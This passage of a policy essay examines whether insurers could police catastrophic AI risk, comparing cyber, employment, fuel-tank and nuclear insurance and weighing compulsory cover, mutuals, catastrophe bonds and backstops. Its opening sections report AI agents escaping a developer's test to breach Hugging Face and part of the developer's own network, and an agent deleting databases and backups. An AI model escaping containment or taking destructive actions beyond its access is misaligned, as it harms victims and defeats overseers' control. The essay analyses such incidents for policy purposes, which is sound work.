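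However, the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI says the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. An underwriter who insures an airline's chatbot could reasonably conclude that she can learn little about her own customer from the breach. The breach is much more relevant to the policies that developers buy, because developers run their least tested models inside their own networks.

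The incidents that do produce claims teach insurers something different:

| Incident | Reported harm | What an insurer might pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Stolen passwords, limited internal data | The victim's investigation and repairs |
| Anthropic's tests | Three organisations breached, no reported damage | Probably little |
| US government websites | Unexpected access by agents | No known claim |
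| PocketOS | Deleted databases and backups | Uncertain, because the agent had valid access |
| Sysdig's ransomware case | A destroyed database | Lost data and interrupted business |

Sysdig's case is the most likely of these to cause a large cyber claim. Artzt and deVadoss say the agent got in through a flaw that the software's maker had already fixed and credentials that nobody had ever changed. An insurer that paid such a claim would learn to require faster updates and better passwords, but it would have much less reason to ask who built the agent's model and why the model did not refuse to help.

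The same is true of the wider rise in attacks. In Reuters' *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*, the broker Marsh reported that its clients had 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May. Marsh attributed many of them to attackers' use of AI, and said attackers were getting faster at finding old weaknesses such as outdated software and poor identity checks. Two fortnights are a small sample, but a lasting rise of that size would affect insurance prices.

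Better defences at thousands of insured companies would also make it harder for an escaped agent to spread. In the Hugging Face attack, agents used passwords that account holders had left exposed on the internet. An insurer could plausibly have pressed its policyholders to find and cancel those passwords. The agents also used flaws that nobody had known about, so ordinary updates would not have been enough. Underwriting can therefore help limit the damage from a loss of control, even if it does little to stop agents from escaping.

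### What changed after the breach

OpenAI changed its practice much faster than an annual insurance renewal would have required. It blocked the test on July 20, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the prototype. It also delayed training runs for its most advanced models. Its new rules include more isolated test environments, less internet access, tighter control of model weights and more automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. They also set stricter alignment requirements throughout development, which go well beyond anything in AIUC-1. In late September, OpenAI delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

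No public report appears to credit an insurer with any of these changes. OpenAI named METR, Redwood, its outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike as participants in the response. An insurer may still have been involved privately, since cyber insurers often arrange lawyers and investigators for their policyholders. But OpenAI had stronger reasons to act than its insurance premium. Its agents had taken over part of its own research network, the victim had reported the attack to law enforcement, and OpenAI's next models would be more capable.

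The outside evaluators from METR could describe what the agents had done, but they had little formal power and couldn't require OpenAI to fix anything. Their remit didn't cover OpenAI's plans for preventing another breach, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published report. The team spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. METR also acknowledged that it had considered how its wording might affect developers' willingness to invite investigators in future.

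METR has since called for fuller independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reports that investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR expects an investigation to take weeks or months. A claims adjuster might ask many of the same questions after a $50 million loss, but insurers don't have to send one when there is no large claim.

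Insurers could learn from near misses without waiting for claims. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, is dated four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and one day before OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in it. An AI system wrote the entry's classification. An underwriter would need the later investigations to judge which precautions had failed. Insurers could require developers to cooperate with such investigations as a condition of cover, even after incidents that cost the insurer nothing. A developer that found this too intrusive could look for another insurer or consider paying its own claims, as OpenAI has.

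## What happened when insurers policed other dangerous activities?

AI insurance is too new to show whether underwriting prevents grave harm, but insurers have a longer record with hacking, workplace discrimination, pollution and nuclear power. To learn from that record about the gravest AI risks, we need to know whether insurers made rare, severe harm less likely in each field. A fall in claims doesn't show that they did, because claims can fall while the harm continues, or when only small harms become rarer.

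### Two decades of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest parallel to AI insurance because both involve software that changes quickly, attackers who adapt to new defences, and customers who depend on the same few suppliers. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers did little to reduce their customers' risks.

One cause was a lack of data. American states required companies to report stolen personal data, so insurers could count those breaches, and most early policies covered little else. Companies seldom had to report ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, and most kept quiet to protect their reputations. Insurers did not foresee the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

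Insurers also struggled to tell good security from bad, because most relied on questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, even if it had left it off on an old email server. Insurers couldn't see such details, so they set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry.

Suppose two companies with equal revenue each pay a $60,000 premium, but one spends $200,000 a year more on security. That company gets no discount for the extra spending. Even the 25% discount that some cyber insurers offer for excellent security would save it only $15,000. Closer inspection would help insurers reward companies with better security, but Schwarcz and Wolff say that brokers and customers resist it, and an insurer that insists on it may lose the business.

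Cyber insurers learned less than they might have from the claims they paid. The lawyers they send after a breach sometimes keep the findings secret, so insurers and policyholders may never find out which safeguards were in place. Trout cites a 2021 study by Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham, which similarly found that new data tools had changed insurers' behaviour very little, and mostly in symbolic ways.

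Defenders of cyber insurers credit them with spreading multi-factor authentication. Riedenstein says it became standard because insurers grew nervous in the 2010s about cyber risks they couldn't assess. She gives no data, and software companies and regulators were also promoting it, so it's unclear how much insurers contributed. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require it, along with firewalls and encryption. Small companies without security staff may well have adopted it sooner because of insurers.

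A second login step can prevent both small and disastrous attacks, since a stolen password may open a shop's mailbox or a hospital's records. But the worst attacks can bypass it. NotPetya reached many of its first victims through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and a login code would not have stopped it.

Cyber insurers have mostly handled the risk of one attack hitting thousands of customers at once by limiting how much cover they sell and keeping deductibles high. This protects the insurers but doesn't make the attack less likely. Trout notes that a few large insurers sell big cyber policies and invest in modelling and prevention for those customers, though he doesn't show that this has prevented any large attack. Ransom cover may even encourage criminals, who can expect an insured victim to pay.

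### Fewer lawsuits without less harm

A liability insurer pays for successful claims rather than for harm, so it can save money by helping policyholders behave better or by helping them win in court.

Trout cites Shauhin Talesh's *Legal Intermediaries* (2015), which found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them to avoid lawsuits and did much less to promote healthy workplaces.

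Suppose a company's managers unfairly dismiss 20 people a year, and its insurer pays $100,000 to each of the six who sue and win. Training that halved the unfair dismissals would save the insurer about $300,000 a year. A lawyer might save it just as much by teaching managers to build a file on each employee before dismissing them, if the files defeated half of the lawsuits that would otherwise succeed. The insurer will prefer the lawyer if the lawyer costs less, even though 20 people a year would still lose their jobs unfairly.

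These disputes are frequent and fairly small, so by themselves they are weak evidence about catastrophes. Directors' and officers' insurance is a closer parallel, because misconduct by executives can ruin a large company and cost investors billions. Trout cites work by Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, who found that its insurers often fail to take steps that could meaningfully limit corporate wrongdoing. Their finding is a reason to doubt that directors' insurance will push AI executives to act on safety warnings.

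### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

The best-measured success involves pollution from underground fuel tanks, most of which belong to gas stations. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) studied these tanks in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*. Older tanks were bare steel, which corrodes and lets fuel seep into groundwater.

Federal rules from the late 1980s required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay to clean up a leak, either with insurance of at least $1 million per leak or through a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged owners without regard to the condition of their tanks. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its gasoline tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund. Michigan's owners then had to buy private insurance, and the insurers charged less for safer tanks.

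The researchers used 14 years of records from individual stations to compare Michigan with neighbouring states that kept their funds. The comparison was necessary because leaks were likely to become rarer everywhere, as federal rules gave owners until 1998 to protect or close old tanks. The share of tanks that leaked in Michigan fell by more than 20% relative to the neighbours, which meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years. At an average cleanup cost of $125,000, this saved around $400 million. Private insurers achieved this by giving owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks before they leaked.

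Taxpayers bore the cost of the state funds, so every owner preferred the fund for as long as it existed. Careful owners therefore hadn't simply chosen private insurance. Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but the federal penalty was $11,000 a day, so hiding a leak for twelve days would have cost more than the average cleanup.

The study is strong evidence that risk-based pricing makes policyholders more careful than flat pricing does. But because it compares two kinds of insurance, it doesn't show that insured stations are more careful than uninsured ones, as they would have to be for insurance to have a net regulatory effect.

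Many gas stations are small businesses, and a serious cleanup can cost more than all the profit a station will ever make. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that fines work badly on such firms because they can declare bankruptcy after a leak and avoid paying. An insurance premium is harder to avoid because it is due every year, before anything has leaked.

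The tanks also suggest that policing routine losses can prevent severe ones when both have the same causes. A leak doesn't stop by itself and usually gets worse, so a corroded tank that costs $60,000 to clean up this month could eventually force a town to close its wells if nobody noticed the leak. Small and severe leaks therefore share almost all of their causes, and replacing the tank prevents both. But the 3,000 avoided leaks include leaks of every size, so the figure doesn't show how many wells the insurers saved.

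### Does insurance work better against larger disasters?

Trout thinks studies of environmental insurance show that buying insurance makes companies more careful about catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. For frequent, minor pollution, he thinks it makes them slightly more careful at best and sometimes less careful. If the same were true of AI, underwriting would help most with catastrophic risks, which are the most important.

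For minor pollution, Trout relies on two studies of insurance in China. *New Evidence of Moral Hazard* (Shiyi Chen and colleagues, 2022) examined how liability insurance affected companies' environmental performance, and Trout reads its results as a net increase in harm. He reads a study of pollution insurance by Beibei Shi and colleagues (2023) as showing a weak improvement at best. He gives no effect size for either study, so they are hard to compare with the 20% fall in Michigan. China and Michigan also differ in their courts, regulators and insurers, and any of these differences, rather than the size of the harm, could explain the different results.

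The evidence that insurance reduces catastrophic pollution is weaker still. Trout cites four works. Two are the studies of underground tanks, where the average cleanup cost $125,000. Elsewhere in his article, he defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than $100 million of harm. The third work, judging by its title, is a theoretical model of pollution insurance, and the fourth is a general book from 1997. Trout doesn't report a measured fall in oil spills.

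The evidence from the tanks supports a narrower version of his claim. A $125,000 cleanup is small for an insurer but may ruin a gas station, so insurance may improve care when the harm is large compared with what the policyholder owns. Trout also cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of bankruptcy and insurance among drilling companies, which suggests that compulsory insurance can improve environmental outcomes. If so, insurance could do the most to improve care at AI start-ups with a few million dollars, and much less at a company as rich as Anthropic unless the harm was enormous.

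Research on driving suggests that insurance's effect on safety also depends on whether insurers can see how careful their customers are. Trout cites one study that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance, with effects on traffic deaths. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021) found that drivers who let an insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount became 30% safer. These drivers were already safer than average, so the same offer might affect others less. Still, insurance seems to have reduced car accidents, a frequent kind of loss, when insurers monitored drivers.

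The fuel tanks fit this explanation too. A tank's age and material are easy to check, and private insurers based their prices on them while the state funds did not. Cyber insurers can't easily check how a company has configured its security, and they have had much less success. How easily insurers can check a risk seems to explain the record at least as well as severity does. This makes insurance less promising for the gravest AI risks, because insurers can't easily test the safeguards against them.

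Trout's theory could still be right about large policies, because events like nuclear accidents are too rare to give an insurer hundreds of claims to learn from. A laboratory experiment he cites also found that people relaxed their precautions less after insuring against very unlikely losses than after insuring against likelier ones. But the participants were individuals, and they may have been ignoring the unlikely losses even before they bought insurance.

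### Who pays for a nuclear accident?

Of these cases, nuclear power comes closest to the scale of an AI catastrophe. In the 1950s, the prospect of enormous damages discouraged private companies from building reactors. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) explains that Congress passed the Act in 1957 to remove this barrier and to ensure there would be money for victims. The Act limits how much the industry can owe after an accident and sets out who pays first.

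The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a 2025 summary by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the current amounts:

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million per site |
| Shared payments | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Anything above that | Congress decides whether to provide relief | No fixed amount |

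If claims threaten to exceed the first two layers, the owners can also owe a surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

Suppose an accident caused $10 billion of damage to the public. The insurer would pay the first $500 million, and the owners would pay the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million for each reactor. If the damage were $20 billion, the insurer, the owners and the surcharge would together provide about $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining $3.7 billion.

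American Nuclear Insurers (2021), a pool of insurance companies, said in a letter to a lawyer that it was believed to be the only source of nuclear liability cover in the United States, and that it insured every operating commercial power reactor there. Other American liability and property policies exclude nuclear accidents, so there is little doubt about which insurer must pay.

The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the $500 million limit. At the 6–10% rate that insurers mentioned to Trout for catastrophic AI liability, the same limit would cost $30–50 million a year. If half of the nuclear premium went towards claims, it would cover one full $500 million loss about every 900 years. Insurers would be unlikely to accept that price unless they thought the worst accidents were very rare, but the price also reflects decades of experience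 that AI insurers don't have.

The shared layer gives reactor owners a reason to care about one another's safety. After the $10 billion accident, an owner with two reactors would owe $200 million for another owner's mistake. But the same rule weakens the careless owner's incentive to prevent accidents, because their one reactor would bear only about 1% of the damage above $500 million. Trout notes that the charge is essentially flat, so a well-run plant owes as much as a badly run one.

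Congress added this layer of shared liability in 1975, but according to Trout, the owners created neither a mutual nor an effective body to police themselves until after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

That accident showed that the insurance could compensate people quickly. Insurers had $140 million of cover available. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and replaced the lost wages of more than 600 people and families. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million, including legal costs. But insurance hadn't been enough to prevent the accident, which happened 22 years after the Act became law.

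### Did the insurers make reactors safer?

American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers who follow a plant from design through construction and operation. Its *Engineering for Safety* says that they inspect plants to help set premiums and recommend ways to make accidents less likely and less harmful. They also examine reactors that nobody has built yet, and the insurance broker WTW interviews the director responsible for this work in *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026). An AI insurer, by contrast, usually first sees a model after it is finished.

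After an inspection, the engineers give the plant an Engineering Rating Factor, which raises or lowers its premium. If a poor rating added 20%, a single-reactor site would pay another $220,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour would bring in that much in five and a half hours. The NRC can order a plant to shut down, which would cost the owner of that reactor $960,000 a day in lost sales, so the regulator can threaten a far larger loss than the insurer can by raising the premium.

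The insurer does have one comparable threat, which is to cancel the policy. Plants must carry liability cover and no other company appears to sell it, so cancellation would put an owner in serious trouble. The engineers might also find a fault that everyone else had missed, in which case the size of the discount would hardly matter.

Owners insure the plants themselves through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that an owner might be unable to pay for decontamination, so it now requires at least $1.06 billion of this cover at each site. Only NEIL provides it. The credit-rating agency AM Best reports that NEIL has its own loss-prevention department, supported by nuclear engineers, and can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium if it runs short of money. NEIL has never had to make such a demand.

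Trout says nearly all of the best-known cases of insurers acting as regulators involve mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders. The policyholders therefore keep the savings from any accident the insurer prevents. They also understand the business, and they will complain to a member who is careless.

NEIL's members have a further incentive that AI developers lack, because a meltdown that endangers the public also wrecks their own expensive reactor. An insurer that protects the reactor therefore protects the public too. If an AI model helped someone spread a virus, however, the developer's own computers would be undamaged.

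This evidence shows that nuclear insurers try to improve safety, but not how much safer they have made reactors. The NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body, also inspect the same plants. American Nuclear Insurers describes its inspections as a supplement to theirs and keeps in touch with both organisations to avoid repeating their work.

Researchers could measure the effect of private insurance on fuel tanks because Michigan changed its system and its neighbours didn't. Reactors offer no such comparison, because the same insurer, regulator and industry body cover all of them. Comparing reactor safety before and after 1979 doesn't help much either. The accident at Three Mile Island that year changed the industry's own arrangements and the NRC's insurance rules at around the same time, and must also have frightened everyone who ran a reactor.

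Severe accidents are also too rare to settle the question. Suppose that each reactor would have a 1-in-10,000 chance of a severe accident every year without the insurers' inspections, and that the inspections halve that chance. With 95 reactors, the chance of 50 years without a severe accident would be about 62% without the inspections and 79% with them, so such a record would be only weak evidence that the inspections worked.

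Researchers would have more data if they studied lesser events, such as failed pumps and unplanned shutdowns, which American Nuclear Insurers reviews. These events are better evidence than workers' injuries, which misled BP, because they concern the equipment that keeps the reactor under control. But if they became less common, researchers would still have to work out whether the NRC, INPO or the insurers had caused the decline.

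Nuclear insurers have probably helped somewhat, because they add another set of expert inspectors with money at stake. It is much less likely that they would have achieved the same results alone. Nuclear power is therefore better evidence that insurers can usefully supplement a strong regulator than that they can replace one.

### Which of these conditions does AI meet?

Trout finds that insurers prevent more losses when they have a few large customers, high policy limits, specialist staff and clear rules about who is liable. Nuclear power meets all four conditions. Fuel tanks meet only some of them, although the measured evidence for tanks is much stronger. They had many owners, most of them small, and insurers could check a tank without the specialist staff that a nuclear plant requires. The minimum policy limit was low, at $1 million, but this was eight times the cost of an average cleanup,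 so insurers expected to pay for nearly all of a typical leak. This suggests that a limit's effect depends mainly on its size relative to the harm.

In both cases, owners also had to have insurance and inspectors could check the most important precautions, two features missing from that list. The table compares the two cases with the companies that train the most capable AI models and the much larger number of businesses that use those models.

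| Condition | Fuel tanks | Nuclear power | AI developers, for catastrophes | Businesses using AI, for routine losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few policyholders | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| High limit compared with the harm | Yes | Up to about $16 billion | No | Usually |
| Specialist insurers | Less necessary | Yes | Very few | A few |
| Clear liability | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Precautions that insurers can check | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Often |
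| Compulsory cover | Yes | Yes | No | No |

AI developers clearly meet the first condition, because there are so few leading ones that an insurer could study each closely. They are furthest from meeting the second. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would pay for 0.6% of a $50 billion disaster, while the money available under the Price-Anderson Act would pay for almost a third of a nuclear accident of that size.

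Liability is also much less clear for AI than it was for tanks. Federal rules required tank owners to report any leak they could detect and specified how to clean it up, so an owner gained little by arguing about who was careless. Trout expects clear, strict rules of this kind to push insurers towards preventing harm, because they can save less money through legal manoeuvres. Negligence law for AI developers is unsettled, so insurers may save more through good lawyers than through good engineers, as happened with employment claims.

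Having specialist staff may be the hardest condition to meet quickly. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that most insurers will have people who can examine an AI system's code and components. Start-ups that specialise in AI insurance employ such people, but the technology changes faster than they can gain experience of it. The nuclear insurer's director in the WTW interview has worked there for 15 years, much of that time on reactors older than his career, whereas an AI underwriter with 15 years' experience would have spent most of it on systems that are no longer used.

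Fuel tanks and reactors offer little guidance on mass-casualty misuse because they have no customers who might turn them against the public. Kidnap insurance is a closer parallel because it also involves criminals. Cover can make someone a more attractive target, since kidnappers can expect a larger ransom. Trout reports that insurers have worked hard to counter this, and that researchers attribute their success partly to the small number of insurers that control the market. But insurers can negotiate with kidnappers because kidnappers want money and can gain from releasing a hostage, whereas they would have nothing to negotiate with a group that wants to start a pandemic.

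## What would make insurers answer for catastrophic AI risk?

Owners of fuel tanks and nuclear reactors have to buy insurance. AI developers don't, and they gain little by insuring damages that would bankrupt them anyway. Trout therefore thinks lawmakers would have to require developers to buy catastrophe cover, and he compares a badly designed mandate with a better one. He works for AIUC, which arranges AI insurance, so a mandate could expand his employer's market. However, AIUC did not fund the article, and the version he prefers would give the business to a mutual or a pool of established insurers.

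### A mandate that would miss the catastrophes

Suppose a law required thousands of companies that build or use AI to carry $100 million of liability cover, but let insurers add exclusions and accepted a policy from any insurer. Trout expects that several insurers specialising in unusual risks would compete on price to win a share of the new market and the claims data that came with it. Most would make only a modest effort to estimate the risk beforehand, and would correct their prices once claims arrived. Insurers can learn about common losses such as invented refunds this way, but not about engineered pandemics.

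Insurers would also exclude weapons and critical infrastructure failures if the law let them. Banning those exclusions would help, but the low limit would still leave insurers with little at stake. The weapons safeguard in the earlier example costs $300,000 a year and is worth $5 million a year to society, but it would save an insurer with a $100 million limit only $5,000 a year. One industry insider told Trout that insurers might at best form a working group on catastrophic AI risks, and at worst give the job to someone who was already busy.

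The largest developers could avoid outside insurers by using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. The developer would still bear the cost of any claim its captive paid, and the captive's inspectors would answer to the people they were inspecting. Trout expects captives to do little or nothing about overconfident founders or the race for customers.

### A mandate aimed at them

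Trout's better mandate differs on every point:

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes that the law names |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | None for weapons, infrastructure failure or systemic failures of AI agents |
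| Accepted insurers | Any, including captives | Only those with a strong credit rating, and no single-company captives |

With a $2 billion limit, the weapons safeguard would save the insurer $100,000 a year. That is 20 times as much as under the shallow mandate but only a third of what the safeguard costs, so the insurer would lose money on a discount large enough to pay for it. The insurer could instead make the safeguard a condition of cover. The developer would have to accept, because the law would require it to have a policy and it would struggle to find another insurer.

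The narrow mandate would also make insurers less likely to divert attention from catastrophes to smaller losses. An insurer that covered only catastrophes would pay nothing for claims over song lyrics or false refunds, so it would have no reason to have its inspectors look for those problems. Trout would require insurers to search systematically for new threats, perhaps together with the government, because insurers price known dangers better than those they have never considered.

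At the 6–10% rates that insurers mentioned to Trout for smaller policies, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year. Trout suggests that the required cover could grow with a company's activity if the law also applied to smaller developers. The law could make cover cheaper by making one party exclusively liable, so that insurers didn't have to hold money against the same disaster under several companies' policies. It could also cap the developer's liability, though too low a cap would weaken the incentive to be careful.

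Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to sell a policy this large. If nobody else sold one, the requirement would amount to a ban on frontier AI, which he considers a "pyrrhic victory".

### Who would sell a $2 billion policy?

Trout would prefer the insurer to be a mutual owned by the frontier developers. A mutual returns surplus to its members, so its premiums should be lower than a commercial insurer's. It could also borrow engineers from its members, as the nuclear industry does, which would help because most of the expertise is inside the companies being insured.

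Suppose five AI developers formed a mutual that insured each of them for $2 billion. If one caused a disaster and claimed the full amount, an equal split would cost each member $400 million, or 20% of the claim. The owner of a single nuclear reactor bears only about 1% of that industry's shared payments, so each AI developer would have much more reason to complain about a careless member. Members' premiums would also pay for prevention, including safety research that would benefit all of them but that none would fund alone.

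But five companies are too few to pool risk well. If each had a 1% chance of a full claim every year, the mutual would pay $100 million a year on average, and would need 20 years of premiums at that level to cover a single claim. Its members would have to promise more money on demand, as the owners of nuclear plants do. An AI disaster might also frighten away every member's customers and investors at once, just when the mutual asked for the money. Trout and colleagues think a mutual would need the expertise of traditional insurers, but don't expect those insurers to supply most of the money.

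Negligence law could also give an industry-wide mutual a reason to keep safety standards low. Trout proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Developers could then no longer avoid liability by meeting a low industry standard.

If the developers couldn't agree to form a mutual, Trout would have the government threaten to create a joint underwriting association, which would force insurance companies to share the business. He expects such an association to mean much higher premiums and somewhat less prevention. The threat alone might get the developers to cooperate.

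### Three objections to compulsory cover

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Trout agrees that this will be difficult, but says a government agency would have the same trouble. He also argues that a crude premium can do some good. A premium based mainly on the scale of a company's operations doesn't reward better safeguards, but it does make rapid expansion more expensive, which may be worthwhile if competition is leading developers to release products too fast.

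Insurers might also lobby against expanding developers' liability further. Trout replies that injured people's lawyers have influence too, and that courts tend to award higher damages when they know a defendant is insured. He cites a study of the American tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s, which found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had much influence. This is only modestly reassuring about a mutual owned by a few of the world's richest companies, because it could lobby with far more money and a single purpose.

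Lawmakers might also conclude that insurers were already managing the risk, and so never build a competent public regulator. Trout considers this a serious concern and does not claim to settle it. He points out that private rules often work better when companies fear public ones, and that insurers sometimes test a precaution before the government requires it, as happened with airbags.

### Selling the risk to investors

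Insurers could also raise money by selling catastrophe bonds. The investors' money goes into a trust and earns unusually high interest. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer takes some or all of the money to pay claims. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends.

These bonds would cover losses above the limits of ordinary insurance and could draw on far more money than insurers have. But they are expensive because investors must put up the full amount in advance. Trout and colleagues report that the bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

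The larger difficulty is deciding when an AI bond should pay. An earthquake bond can use the magnitude that seismologists measure. Leung and colleagues say AI has no such accepted measure, and that payouts triggered by an outage at a model provider or the withdrawal of a model may not match insurers' losses. A bond that paid after a two-day outage might pay when nobody was badly hurt, yet pay nothing if the model helped someone make a virus without ever going offline.

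A catastrophe bond would supply money for victims but do little by itself to prevent the catastrophe, because investors have no inspectors inside the company and somebody else would have to do the testing before they could judge the price. Some people hope the price would reveal investors' collective view of the danger, but Trout and colleagues are doubtful because investors know much less than the developers.

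### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making frontier AI companies collectively liable for any catastrophic damages that remain after the company at fault has paid all it can, partly so that the companies would monitor one another.

Suppose one of five developers causes a $100 billion disaster. It pays $20 billion before going bankrupt, and the other four owe $20 billion each. Each would save an average of $1 million a year if their rival installed the weapons safeguard, which is more than three times what the safeguard costs, so they could afford to pay for it themselves. The developer at fault still pays first, so it has more reason to be careful than a reactor owner who shares most of the cost equally with everyone else.

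Having developers cover one another's losses could pay for losses far above a $2 billion policy, but only while the other developers stayed solvent. Each developer would also have a reason to inspect its rivals, but would be reluctant to show them its own unreleased models. The industry would probably need a neutral body to do the inspecting, which a mutual insurer could provide.

Developers outside the scheme are another weakness. A careful American company might have to pay for a careless American rival, but neither could easily collect from a foreign company whose model caused the disaster. Weil warns that courts may struggle to enforce a judgment against a developer with few assets in the victims' country. He suggests treaties requiring countries to enforce one another's judgments.

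### What would the government pay?

A government backstop would sit above all of this. Trout and colleagues sketch a version based on nuclear insurance, in which insurers pay first, the industry pays next and the government covers the excess. CSIS supports the same order and describes the sketch as having about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. With a $20 billion pool, a $100 billion disaster would divide as follows:

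| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $0.5 billion | Insurers |
| Industry pool | $20 billion | Frontier developers |
| Backstop | $79.5 billion | Taxpayers |

Taxpayers would bear almost 80% of the loss, so without further conditions, the companies would have little reason to prevent that part of it. Trout and colleagues reply that taxpayers already carry this risk, because no government could credibly refuse to help after such a disaster. A government that explicitly promised help could demand something in return, such as security measures, disclosure or regular payments. It could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks, which no private evaluator could produce.

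A backstop without such conditions may make matters worse. Trout and colleagues describe the federal terrorism insurance programme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare the backstop now but wait for better loss data before committing to amounts. It also wants the law to define in advance what counts as a catastrophic AI event and who decides. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. Leung and colleagues think an AI backstop has little political support for now because no disaster has yet created pressure for one.

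In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposed a more ambitious scheme, in which the government would insure developers itself and charge each a fee based on its risk. Suppose one developer had a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and its fee reflected that risk. The developer would pay $10 million a year, and the weapons safeguard would cut that by $5 million. This saving equals the safeguard's full value to society, and the developer would receive it every year without waiting for a disaster or a lawsuit.

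The fee would depend on a survey of experts, including the developers. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum to encourage honest answers. This method asks people for their own estimate and for a prediction of what others will say, then rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. But a developer could gain millions from a lower fee, so the reward for honesty would have to be large. And nobody could check whether the true risk was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, a difference that would change the fee from $10 million to $100,000. In a later article, Trout acknowledges that methods for helping governments price such risks still need considerable work.

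The government would spend the fees on safety research by matching developers' own contributions. Under the usual formula for this kind of matching, called quadratic financing, a project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the individual contributions. A project that four developers support with $1 million each would receive $16 million, while one that a single developer supports with $4 million would receive only that $4 million. The formula therefore favours research that several rivals find useful, which is the kind they otherwise have least reason to fund.

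### Who should check the developers?

Several American bills would rely on private inspectors instead of insurers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Supporters now usually call these bodies independent verification organisations.

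Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would choose and pay their own inspectors. He compares this to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities could shop for a lenient credit-rating agency. The government could revoke a lenient inspector's licence, but it could recognise leniency only if it had the expertise that the inspectors were supposed to supply.

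Weil would instead make developers buy liability insurance. The insurer could hire the same specialists, but it would lose money if they were wrong. The government would have to set the amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent, but it would not have to judge whether a model is safe. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company, and a major new training run or the public release of a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment.

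CSIS replies that the rating agencies had no public supervisor, whereas the verification bills require licences. Connecticut's and Ohio's versions also bar inspectors from owning shares in the companies they inspect. CSIS adds that an insurer could use an inspector's report and still have its own money at stake. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the verification model, paid for the CSIS study.

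Both arrangements are weakest for the largest disasters. Weil accepts that once a loss exceeds what an insurer can pay, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to publish their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect.

He still expects insurance to reduce those dangers, because protection against model theft, better containment and closer monitoring help prevent both large and small losses. This is more plausible for his proposal than for AIUC-1, since his insurers would inspect the developer itself, but the measures that prevent small losses still overlap little with those that guard against biological weapons.

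None of these arrangements would work if developers weren't liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) make this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* about a proposal to rely on insurance alone. An insurer pays nothing for a harm that its policyholder doesn't have to pay for, so a certificate that protects a developer from lawsuits also removes the insurer's reason to prevent the harm.

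### Paying for disasters that nearly happened

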